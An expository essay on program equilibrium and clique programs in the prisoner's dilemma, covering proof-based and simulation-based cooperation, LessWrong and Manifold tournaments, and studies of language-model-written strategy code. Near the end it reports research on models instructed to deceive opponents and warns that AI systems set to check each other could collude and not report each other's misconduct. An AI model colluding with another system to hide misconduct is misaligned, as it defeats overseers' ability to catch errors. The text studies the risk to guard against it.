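A programmer could also give the program a list of other texts to accept. Barasz and colleagues find this inelegant because the people who write the list have to do all the reasoning in advance. The list is also easy to get wrong. If Row's program accepts A, but A is an ordinary clique program, A defects because Row's text doesn't match its own, and Row gets 0. Every program on the list has to accept the others in return, as in Howard's symbiotic pair, so adding one member means rewriting all of them.

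### Why programs cannot simply compare behaviour

The natural way to relax the exact-match requirement is to compare what the programs do instead of their text. Van der Hoek and colleagues write out a program with the same form as Tennenholtz's, except that it tests whether the two programs are behaviourally equivalent. Two programs are equivalent if they compute the same function, which assigns an action to every combination of texts a program might receive. Van der Hoek and colleagues then drop the idea as unrealistic, because no general procedure can tell whether two programs are equivalent.

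Nakayama derives this limit from Rice's theorem, which applies to any property that depends only on the function a program computes, and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it has such a property. "Computes the same function as A" is a property of this kind.

No checker can always tell whether a program is equivalent to A. If one could, we could use it to find out whether any program M stops. We would write a new program that first runs M and then, if M stops, does whatever A would do. This program is equivalent to A if M stops, and never produces an output if M runs forever. Checking whether it is equivalent to A would therefore tell us whether M stops, which no algorithm can do for every M.

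The difficulty remains even though the rules of a program game exclude programs that never answer. One can write a program that runs M for as many steps as there are characters in the opponent's text. If M is still running at that point, the program does what A would do, and if M has stopped, it cooperates. This program always answers. It is equivalent to A only if M never stops, because otherwise it cooperates with every sufficiently long text. Even a checker that only had to work for programs that always halt would therefore solve the halting problem.

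These results apply to general programming languages. A person can easily work out what any program in Tennenholtz's grammar does, but the programs can only compare texts, so they cannot determine what another program does.

Even a perfect checker would not get A and its variant B to cooperate, because they compute different functions. The two programs follow the same rule, but A cooperates with the text of A and B defects against it. A program equivalent to A has to cooperate with A and defect against everything else, including its own copies if its text differs from A's. Such a program can store the text of A and cooperate only with an opponent that matches it. A defects against this program because their texts differ, so A gets 3 and the program gets 0.

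The two programmers need a test that detects when another program applies the same rule to its own text. Rice's theorem rules out a test that identifies all such programs and no others, but it allows tests that accept some of them and reject the rest.

### Ignoring redundant instructions

Nakayama's 2000 paper describes a program that accepts a family of texts instead of a single one. He starts with a finite set of instructions that have no effect, and calls two programs kin if both consist of the same original program with any number of these instructions added at the end. If there are two such instructions, every program has two kin that are one instruction longer, four that are two longer, and so on without limit.

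A program can test whether another program is its kin by stripping the idle instructions from the end of both texts and comparing what remains. This test always finishes and takes little more computation than an ordinary text comparison. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a program that cooperates with its kin and defects against all others. Idle instructions don't change what a program does, so the program and its kin all follow the same rule and cooperate with one another.

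If ten equally likely wordings differed only in this kind of padding, each player's expected payoff would rise from 1.1 to 2. The test doesn't accommodate other differences. Program B, which has the branches of A in the opposite order, still falls outside A's family, and so does a program with an idle instruction in the middle.

The kinship test is an algorithm, so by Rice's theorem each family must leave out some program that computes the same function as its members. This outsider cooperates with every member of the family, but they all defect against it, so it gets 0 each time while they get 3. It also defects against its own copies, since they are not in the family either. Nakayama calls this program self-sacrificing and attributes its altruism to the limits of computation. Such a program could not exist if programs could recognise all their behavioural equivalents.

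In *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, a later version of the work, Nakayama asks which of these programs would survive in an evolving population. The kinship-recognising family is stable because an outsider gets at most 1 against a member, while members get 2 from each other. The self-sacrificing program dies out as long as the family it serves is present.

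Two kinship-recognising programs from different families still defect against each other, so each gets a payoff of only 1. Nakayama considers a program that would cooperate with every kinship-recogniser, whatever its family, and proves that none exists. Being a kinship-recogniser depends on what a program computes, so Rice's theorem applies again. Identifying kinship-recognisers is harder than the halting problem. One can confirm that a program halts by running it and waiting, but no procedure can confirm every kinship-recogniser, and none can confirm every program that is not one. In 2000 Nakayama described this as a fundamental limitation. In the later paper he calls it, reasonably, a natural consequence of basing cooperation on kinship.

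### Conditions on actions instead of texts

Van der Hoek and colleagues give up comparing programs and let each player state a condition about actions, such as "cooperate if and only if the other player cooperates". The ordinary one-shot game does not offer this kind of conditional move. To give these conditions a meaning, they call an outcome coherent if every player's action agrees with that player's own condition. The wording of the condition makes no difference, so "cooperate unless the other player defects" has the same coherent outcomes.

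Some pairs of conditions have exactly one coherent outcome, but others have several or none. In the last column, Row's action comes first.

| Row cooperates if and only if | Column cooperates if and only if | Coherent outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| always | Row cooperates | (C, C) |
| Column cooperates | Row cooperates | (C, C), (D, D) |
| Column cooperates | Row defects | none |
| both cooperate | at least one cooperates | (C, C), (D, C), (D, D) |
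| Row cooperates | Column cooperates | all four |

A player who uses the condition "if and only if the other player cooperates" never gets 0, because cooperating with a defector would violate it. But when both players use it, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equally coherent, and coherence doesn't favor the outcome with better payoffs. If the computer carried out mutual defection, Column could do better by switching to unconditional cooperation, which would leave (C, C) as the only coherent outcome. Whether the two conditions form an equilibrium therefore depends on which coherent outcome the computer carries out, and the players' programs don't determine that.

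Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that exactly one coherent outcome exists whenever the conditions are not circular, for instance when they refer only to earlier moves. This restriction excludes the mutual conditions that make the idea attractive in a one-shot game.

The time needed to compute outcomes grows quickly with the size of the game. Anyone can check a proposed outcome in a reasonable time, but deciding whether a coherent outcome exists is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma has only four outcomes to try, while a game with thirty players and two actions each has more than a billion.

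### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues object that a method with several answers, or none, is not an algorithm. They study the program FairBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express facts about what programs do. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

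When FairBot meets another FairBot, both programs cooperate, a result that Barasz and colleagues credit to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev. One would expect both searches to fail, because each program seems to need the other to commit first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and by his account all of them got it wrong at first or gave an invalid argument.

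The proof relies on Löb's theorem. If a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", then it can prove S. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If S is provable, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, and so will cooperate, which makes S true. Peano arithmetic can prove this conditional from the two programs' instructions. By Löb's theorem it can then prove S, so each program finds its proof and cooperates.

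This argument does not require the programs to have the same text. FairBots cooperate even when they are written in different programming languages, and in many cases even when they search for proofs from different axioms. They do not cooperate with A, which defects against every program whose text differs from its own.

FairBot also cooperates with a constant cooperator and gets 2, although it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a fault, and defend the view with a deliberately silly example. Somebody with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect friends. The virus could have mutated and made its host much sicker, but it hasn't, so one can describe it as a constant cooperator in a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody feels obliged to spread it in return. They argue that many things in the world fit this description, and that people exploit most of them without hesitation.

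The improved program from Barasz and colleagues, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent will defect against a constant defector. PrudentBot cooperates with its own copies and with FairBot, but not with a constant cooperator, which fails the second test. For the second proof it may assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and without this assumption it would not cooperate with its own copy. PrudentBot has to consider how the opponent treats a third program because, as Barasz and colleagues prove, a program of this class that considers only how the opponent treats the program itself cannot both cooperate with FairBot and defect against a constant cooperator.

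Proof search also misses some suitable partners. Barasz and colleagues describe versions of FairBot that require progressively stronger assumptions before they cooperate. They state, without including the proof, that any program of this class that defects against a program that always defects fails to cooperate with the later versions.

The main drawback is the search for a proof. In their formal treatment, Barasz and colleagues put no limit on the length of a proof, so the programs they analyse could not run on a real computer. Critch's FairBot has a limit and therefore always halts. He proves that two such programs cooperate once their limits are high enough, even if the limits differ, provided each program allows longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer. If the limits are too low, neither program finds a proof and both defect. The theorem guarantees that a sufficient limit exists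 but does not give its value.

Trying every possible proof up to a useful length is infeasible, since even an alphabet of two symbols allows more than 10³⁰ strings of 100 symbols. A cleverer search could help when the opponent is a short, readable program, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* points out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

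### Simulation that is certain to end

Simulating the opponent avoids the need for proofs, but two programs that simulate each other never finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's action. He compares this to tit for tat, where the unconditional cooperation corresponds to the cooperative first move.

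Suppose ε is 0.05 and the program meets its own copy. Each simulation has a 5% chance of being the last, so the chain contains 19 simulations on average and ends with probability 1. The last program in the chain cooperates unconditionally, and every program above it copies that action, so both players always cooperate.

Now suppose that Column submits this program and Row submits one that cooperates with it with probability q. Column's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, which gives Row an expected payoff of

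1 + 2[ε + (1 − ε)q] − q = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

If ε is less than one half, this is highest when q is 1, and Row then gets 2. Two copies are therefore an equilibrium. A constant defector gets 1 + 2ε, or 1.1 when ε is 0.05. Row loses nothing by rewording its program, so this equilibrium, unlike (A, A), is not strict.

The program cooperates with any opponent that cooperates with it, regardless of the opponent's text or how hard it is to understand. This includes opponents that always cooperate. Against an opponent that always defects, however, the program gets 0.95 on average, slightly less than the 1 it could guarantee by defecting. A smaller ε reduces this loss but lengthens the chain of simulations, which averages 999 simulations when ε is 0.001.

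The method fails with three players because the simulations might never end. A program that simulates both opponents starts two simulations, each of which may start two more. When ε is 0.05, each simulation starts 1.9 others on average, so the tenth level would contain about 600.

Simulating one opponent at random keeps the process finite, but the program may then be unable to determine which opponent to punish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, describes a game in which the first player has to punish whichever of the other two defected first. If the first player's program simulates only the second player and observes a defection, it can't determine whether the second player defected first or was retaliating against the third.

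Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer solve this by fixing the depth of the simulation in advance. Each program reads a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first number below ε. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, on shortened versions of the list, so every simulation starts with a lower count and the chain of simulations can never be longer than the original count. Each program also gets a history of what everyone did at each earlier stage, much as in a repeated game, and can base its punishments on that history.

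The payoffs this can achieve depend on where the random numbers come from. If all the programs read the same list, they can reach any payoffs that the players could obtain with a shared coin, as long as each player gets more than their threat point. That goes beyond Theorem 2, in which the programs randomise separately. If each program has its own list, simulation cannot produce every equilibrium payoff that text comparison can, but it comes close in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the players' actions. The prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here is such a game, because Row's payoff of 1 + 2q − p has one term for each player's action.

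### A similarity signal

In 2023 Oesterheld and several co-authors proposed a model in which the players cannot read each other's code and receive only a single number that measures how much they differ. A player might cooperate if the number is below some threshold and defect if it is above. Exact matching is the extreme case in which the number has only two values, "same" and "different". The researchers proved that a suitable measure of difference allows the same cooperative outcomes as full access to code.

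A tolerant comparison is safe only if it responds strongly to the differences that affect how a program treats its opponent. Suppose it counted differing characters, and Column's program cooperated with any text that differed from its own in at most twenty places. Row could copy Column's text, change the two digits that make it cooperate, and get 3 by defecting against a cooperator. Measuring the relevant differences brings back some of the difficulty of comparing behaviour, though a rough measure may be good enough when the agents are not trying to exploit it.

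### What exact matching retains

Text comparison still has practical advantages over its replacements. It always halts, because both texts are finite. It also takes little computation. Program A has fewer than fifty characters, so a computer can compare it with another text in about that many steps. A player can see what A will do by reading three lines, without trusting a proof system or a source of random numbers.

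The table gives each program's expected payoff against four kinds of opponent. These payoffs hold if the proof-based programs have room for the proofs they need and the simulating program uses ε = 0.05.

| Program | Its own copy | The same program, reworded | Constant cooperator | Constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clique program | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Kinship-recognising program | 2 | 2 if only the padding differs, otherwise 1 | 3 | 1 |
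| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Simulating program | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.95 |

The column for constant cooperators matters most in a population. Among FairBots, a constant cooperator gets 2 from everyone, as the FairBots do, so constant cooperators can become common by chance. Once they are common, a defector can outscore the FairBots. In a population of 50 FairBots, 50 constant cooperators and one constant defector, where every program plays every other once, the defector scores 200 and a FairBot scores 199. With 90 FairBots and 10 constant cooperators, the defector would score only 120, while a FairBot would still score 199.

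Clique programs prevent this drift because they defect against unconditional cooperators. In a population of 90 copies of A and 10 constant cooperators, a copy of A scores 208 and a cooperator scores 18. The cooperators cannot spread, so there are never enough of them for defectors to exploit. PrudentBot gives the same protection and also tolerates rewording, but it has to search for two proofs, while A makes only one comparison.

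## Clique programs in tournaments and in code written by language models

Howard's tournament existed only on paper. Since 2013 people have run real contests between programs that can read each other, and more recently language models have written the programs. None of these contests included several copies of a clique program in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The 2013 contest used one-shot games but banned copied code. The later ones used repeated games, in which programs can also cooperate by responding to past moves.

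### One-shot play: the LessWrong tournament of 2013

Alex Mennen organised the 2013 tournament on LessWrong, an online forum. Each entrant submitted one program in Scheme, a dialect of the programming language Lisp. A program received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return C or D. It played one game against every other entry and none against its own copy. The payoffs were again 2, 0, 3 and 1. A program that gave no valid answer was scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent was scored as if the program had defected. The winner received half a bitcoin, then worth about $50.

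Mennen gave each program only its opponent's text, so a program could recognise its own copy only by reconstructing its own text, as MIRROR does. Some entrants asked him to supply both texts. One participant objected that this would spoil a useful test for clique programs. Before cooperating with an opponent, a program could disguise the opponent's code in two different ways and run the two versions against each other. If they defected, the opponent was probably comparing texts. The test would fail if each version could detect the changes to its own code. Mennen continued to supply only the opponent's text.

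Before the deadline, entrants discussed forming a clique. One of them, ThrustVectoring, pointed out that adding an opening check for identical code could improve any program. He then suggested comparing only the first 117 characters, so that entrants could share an opening and write the rest themselves. Another participant warned that a program could contain the same 117 characters and still escape their effect, for example by redefining "true" to mean "false".

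Someone else posted a complete clique template in Scheme and proposed it as a Schelling point, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it. A reader pointed out that the template's instruction to read the clock did nothing for the comparison. The template's author timed the program, found that it ran in about a millisecond, and kept the instruction because the code was already public. The reader replied that nobody could now be sure how many entrants would copy the template exactly and how many would drop the useless line. Whoever persuaded the most people to use their version would have the most partners.

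This problem of choosing between A and B arose in a single forum thread, among people who all wanted to cooperate. They never had to solve it, because Mennen ruled that copying another entrant's code broke the limit of one entry per person. An ordinary clique program would therefore have met no copies of itself and defected in every game.

The tournament had 21 entries, so each program played 20 games, and universal cooperation would have given everyone 40 points. The winner, Margaret Sy, scored 39. Her program and the next two ignored their opponents' code and chose at random, hers with a bias towards defecting. A participant later ran the tournament another 100 times, and the rankings changed considerably.

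| Entrant | Official score | Average of 100 reruns | What the program did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | 39 | 34.95 | Chose at random, usually D |
| rpglover64 | 38 | 32.03 | Chose at random |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | 36 | 32.48 | Chose at random |
| selbram | 34 | 36.15 | Simulated the opponent, but in practice always defected |
| BloodyShrimp | 34 | 34.37 | Simulated the opponent and looked for its own marker |
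| Quinn | 33 | 37.08 | Cooperated with constant cooperators, otherwise waited nine seconds and defected |

The official ranking depended heavily on luck. Three entries always cooperated, yet they scored 24, 26 and 28. In the reruns all three averaged about 26. Random programs did well partly because many opponents chose their moves by simulating them. A random program could cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the actual game.

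BloodyShrimp's program came closest to a clique program. It looked for the marker "LightninRoy" in the opponent's code, and after the tournament BloodyShrimp invited future entrants to include the word. Such a marker has the weakness of the green-beard effect, since a defector can include it too. No other entry in the 2013 tournament had a reason to include it, so the tournament did not test the idea.

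A clique program with no copies to meet behaves like a constant defector, and it might well have finished near the top of the reruns. One participant checked the programs that had cooperated with selbram's entry and found that all but two would always have cooperated with a plain constant defector. However, some entries searched their opponents' code for particular words and could have treated a clique program differently.

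If Mennen had allowed copying, each member of a clique of five would have scored four points more than a constant defector in its place, assuming the other entries treated the two alike. About four points separated first place from fifth in the reruns, so even a small clique could have changed the ranking.

Rankings are a poor test of an equilibrium because an entrant competing for a single prize also wants the others to score badly, while a player in a program equilibrium just wants a high payoff. Quinn's nine-second delay was meant to lower other programs' scores. A program that simulated Quinn's twice would run out of time and get 0 instead of the 1 it would have got from mutual defection, while Quinn's program got 1 either way. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, which mentions Mennen's tournament, recommends rewarding entrants in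 direct proportion to the utility their strategies earn. Under that rule, Quinn would have gained nothing from the delay.

### Repeated play: the Darwin Game of 2020

A group of LessWrong users managed to share code in the Darwin Game, a contest that a user called lsusr ran in late 2020. In each turn, two programs simultaneously name a whole number each, from 0 to 5. If the numbers add up to 5 or less, both programs score the number they named. Otherwise neither scores anything. Each pair plays many turns, and programs that score well make up a larger part of the population in the next round. Zvi Mowshowitz had competed in and written about an earlier version, and lsusr's main change was to let programs read each other's source code.

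The best reply to 3 is 2, so no number is dominant and the game is not a prisoner's dilemma. The players have to agree on who gets the larger share. Two programs that alternate between 3 and 2 average 2.5 points each, the best equal result.

Splitting the points in this game is harder for identical programs than cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. Two copies that receive the same information and do not randomise name the same number. If both name 3, they earn nothing, and if both name 2, they waste a point. Tennenholtz's programs can break such ties with MY INDEX. The Darwin Game group deliberately made their programs' texts differ.

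One player proposed a shared program, CloneBot, in the contest's discussion thread, and others suggested improvements. Each member would submit the same main code along with a "payload", the member's own code, which took over in later rounds. To check whether its opponent was a clone, CloneBot compared only the main code. It then used the payloads to decide which clone would begin with 3. If the difference in their lengths and the round number were both odd or both even, the program with the shorter payload began. Otherwise the other did. This method used no turns, and members could not expect to gain by adjusting the length of their payloads. If two payloads tied, adding the member's name as a comment would break the tie.

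The group also discussed how to treat outsiders. One suggestion was to cooperate with them at first, then turn hostile once clones made up a large part of the population. CloneBot's designer worried that this would give greedy programs too long a lead, and wanted the clones to starve their opponents as soon as they reached critical mass. By Howard's arithmetic, a clique needs enough members before its hostility hurts others more than itself. In *The Darwin Game Rounds 10 to 20*, a player observed that the clones had lost a little ground, and predicted that without critical mass, their growing hostility would hurt the clones more than their opponents.

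A player called Measure described the clone army as "a straightforward example of a bad equilibrium" and asked what would happen if somebody bypassed the code comparison and defected from the group. Measure stayed out, and players who stayed out did not get to see CloneBot's code. According to *The Darwin Game* (2020), lsusr's account of the early rounds of an unofficial run, the first two leaders were MeasureBot and EarlyBirdMimicBot, the only programs that exploited "zero-days", or flaws unknown to those they affect. EarlyBirdMimicBot belonged to a player called Multicore, and lsusr listed it as a member of the clone army.

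Two programs, A Very Social Bot and a_comatose_squirrel, passed as ordinary clones, but their payloads contained code for a secret alliance within the clique, which lsusr named the Recursive Cabal. A comparison that skips part of a program guarantees only the behaviour that the compared part controls, and in this tournament everybody knew that the payload would eventually take over. Howard's idea of checking a shared subroutine has the same limit.

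Multicore, a member of the group, won the official game, which was due to finish on 4 December 2020. The win is weak evidence that the shared code helped, because Multicore had also found a flaw to exploit. Second place went to Insub's CooperateBot, a simple program that tried to reach an even split with cooperative opponents as quickly as possible. In one of the alternate runs that lsusr published, EarlyBirdMimicBot died out in round 243, and five other members of the clone army or the secret alliance died out between rounds 127 and 245.

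A comment on *The Darwin Game*, lsusr's conclusion to the series, describes a harsher use of text recognition, in which the favour goes only one way. Several weak programs could search their opponent's code for a secret password and name 0 whenever they found it. The chosen winner would recognise them in the same way and name 5 every time. Programs outside the plot could not prevent this.

### A contest with 240-character programs

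In a later contest on the prediction-market site Manifold, *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, entrants wrote JavaScript programs of at most 240 characters. The payoffs were again 2, 0, 3 and 1. Each program played a match of 1 to 100 games against every other program and against a copy of itself, and the organiser, Isaac King, averaged the payoffs over each match. Every program received its own text, its opponent's text and the history of play. Of 62 submissions, 42 passed the checks for errors and rule-breaking.

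One of them compared texts:

```
r = (c == s || !c.match('Math')) ? 1 : 0;
```

Here c is the opponent's text, s is the program's own, and 1 means cooperate. Like a clique program, the entry compares the two texts and cooperates with its exact copy. But instead of defecting against all other programs, it also cooperates with any whose text does not contain "Math", the word used in JavaScript to call the random-number generator. It therefore cooperates with a constant defector every time. It scored about 48 points and came 35th, while the constant defector scored 57.

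Multicore won again, with 85 points. If all 42 programs had always cooperated, each would have scored 84. The winning program simulated its opponent's next move and the two moves that would follow if it defected twice. If the simulated opponent cooperated first and then punished both defections, the program played tit for tat. Otherwise, it defected. It recognised its own copy by comparing entry numbers, which King also supplied, so it didn't need to compare texts. Some other entries cooperated only with particular entry numbers. Four of these favoured Multicore, although the top five in Manifold's results would have been the same without their help.

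### Programs written by language models

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, December 2025) tested whether twelve language models could understand strategic code, then had one of them write programs that could read each other's source code.

Their benchmark, SPARC, contains 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, taken from a public Python library. A model reads a program and predicts whether it will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers also tested each model on versions with the comments and class names removed, and on versions with every name replaced by a meaningless string. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right for 88.0% of the first and 84.2% of the second. Asking a model to reason step by step greatly improved its accuracy. On the original code, Mistral Small rose from 40.2%,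 which is worse than chance, to 79.7%. Programs that randomise were harder to predict.

These results show that the models could predict what most of the programs would do, even without helpful names. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that an agent that can tell whether an opponent cooperates conditionally could reciprocate. The benchmark does not quite test that ability, because it gives tit for tat and constant cooperation the same label. Both cooperate for ten rounds with a constant cooperator, but only tit for tat punishes defection.

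For the games, the language model Kimi-K2 wrote the programs for both players. In each of ten "meta-rounds", the players submitted new Python programs, which played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player received 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector received 5 and the other player 0. Before writing its next program, each player could study the opponent's previous program and the history of play. The researchers repeated every pairing ten times. They also used the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid. A player gains one point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses two when the other player takes one of that colour.

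The players were given one of three aims: to maximise payoff, to do so without deception or exploitation, or to do so with deception where it helped. The deceptive players attempted the most exploitation but did not outscore their opponents by much.

The programs used their opponents' code most in the first meta-round and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they also became simpler, as the players settled on variants of tit for tat, which respond to moves and can ignore the code. The players kept adapting to each other, but most of the code reading was now done by the model that wrote the programs rather than by the programs themselves. A second model, GPT-4o, classified only 9.9% of programs after the first meta-round as unrelated to the opponent's previous program.

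The published measures don't show whether any program compared its text with its opponent's. One measure tracks how much the opponent's code influences a program's decisions, but it would not distinguish a text comparison from other kinds of analysis. GPT-4o sorted programs into categories such as countermeasures, exploitation and imitation, but none of these is specific to programs that test for identical text.

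The format would have made a clique hard to form anyway. The players wrote their programs separately, and each saw only the other's previous text. If they had submitted different clique programs, one player would have had to copy the other's program while the other left its own unchanged, and the rules didn't specify which player should copy.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to ask which aims would spread in a large population. They applied replicator dynamics, in which the share x of each type changes at the rate

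x × (the type's average payoff − the population's average payoff).

A type therefore grows when it earns more than the average. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting mixture. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population made up entirely of either the non-deceptive or the deceptive type was stable. These results concern aims given to one model in a repeated game. They do not show that any particular program text is stable, since players with the same aim could write different programs.

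### Programs that know only part of their opponent

Duclaux and colleagues study the one-shot prisoner's dilemma between programs that cannot read each other completely. They used Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to formalize the theory of programs that search for proofs of limited length, and believe they are the first to do so. They also settled an open question about what happens when DupocBot, which defects unless it can prove that its opponent cooperates, meets a related program, CupodBot.

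In their model of partial transparency, a program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's text. The belief assigns a probability to each allowed program. The game's designer chooses a "transparency map", which determines the belief that each submitted program produces. Under full transparency, the belief puts probability 1 on the submitted program. If every program produces the same belief, the players learn nothing and are back in the base game.

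Suppose that, under full transparency, a share x of a large population submits the clique program A and the rest always defect. A copy of A earns 2x + (1 − x) = 1 + x on average, and a defector earns 1. Under replicator dynamics, the share of A grows at the rate x²(1 − x), which is positive whenever both types are present. Growth is slow when A is rare, because a copy seldom meets another copy. The rate is about 0.0001 at a share of 1%, compared with 0.125 at one half.

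Without transparency, A cannot distinguish its copies from defectors, so it has to treat them alike. If it cooperates with both, it earns 2x while a defector earns 1 + 2x, and A's share shrinks towards zero.

Duclaux and colleagues report experiments on the range between these extremes. Greater transparency increased both the cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the cooperation that replicator dynamics selected. Their work concentrates on programs that search for proofs, so the experiments are mainly evidence about those programs and less about programs that compare text. The experiments are also calculations with a fixed set of programs, whereas people could submit unanticipated code to the tournaments.

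The researchers regard this cooperation as a danger when developers set AI systems to check or challenge one another, because it can mean that neither system reports the other's misconduct. To prevent this collusion, a designer might limit what the systems can learn about each other.

The outcome in this model also depends on which facts the designer hides. Suppose a clique program and a constant defector produce the same belief. Any program that cooperates with the clique program must then also cooperate with the defector, so a player can switch to constant defection and get 3, and the cooperative equilibrium disappears. Now suppose two wordings of a clique program produce the same belief, while constant defectors produce a different one. Programs that cooperate whenever they are given the first belief will cooperate across both wordings, and a defector still gets only 1. Hiding the exact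 text would then solve the problem the LessWrong entrants had in 2013, when they could not be sure that everyone would copy the useless line that read the clock.
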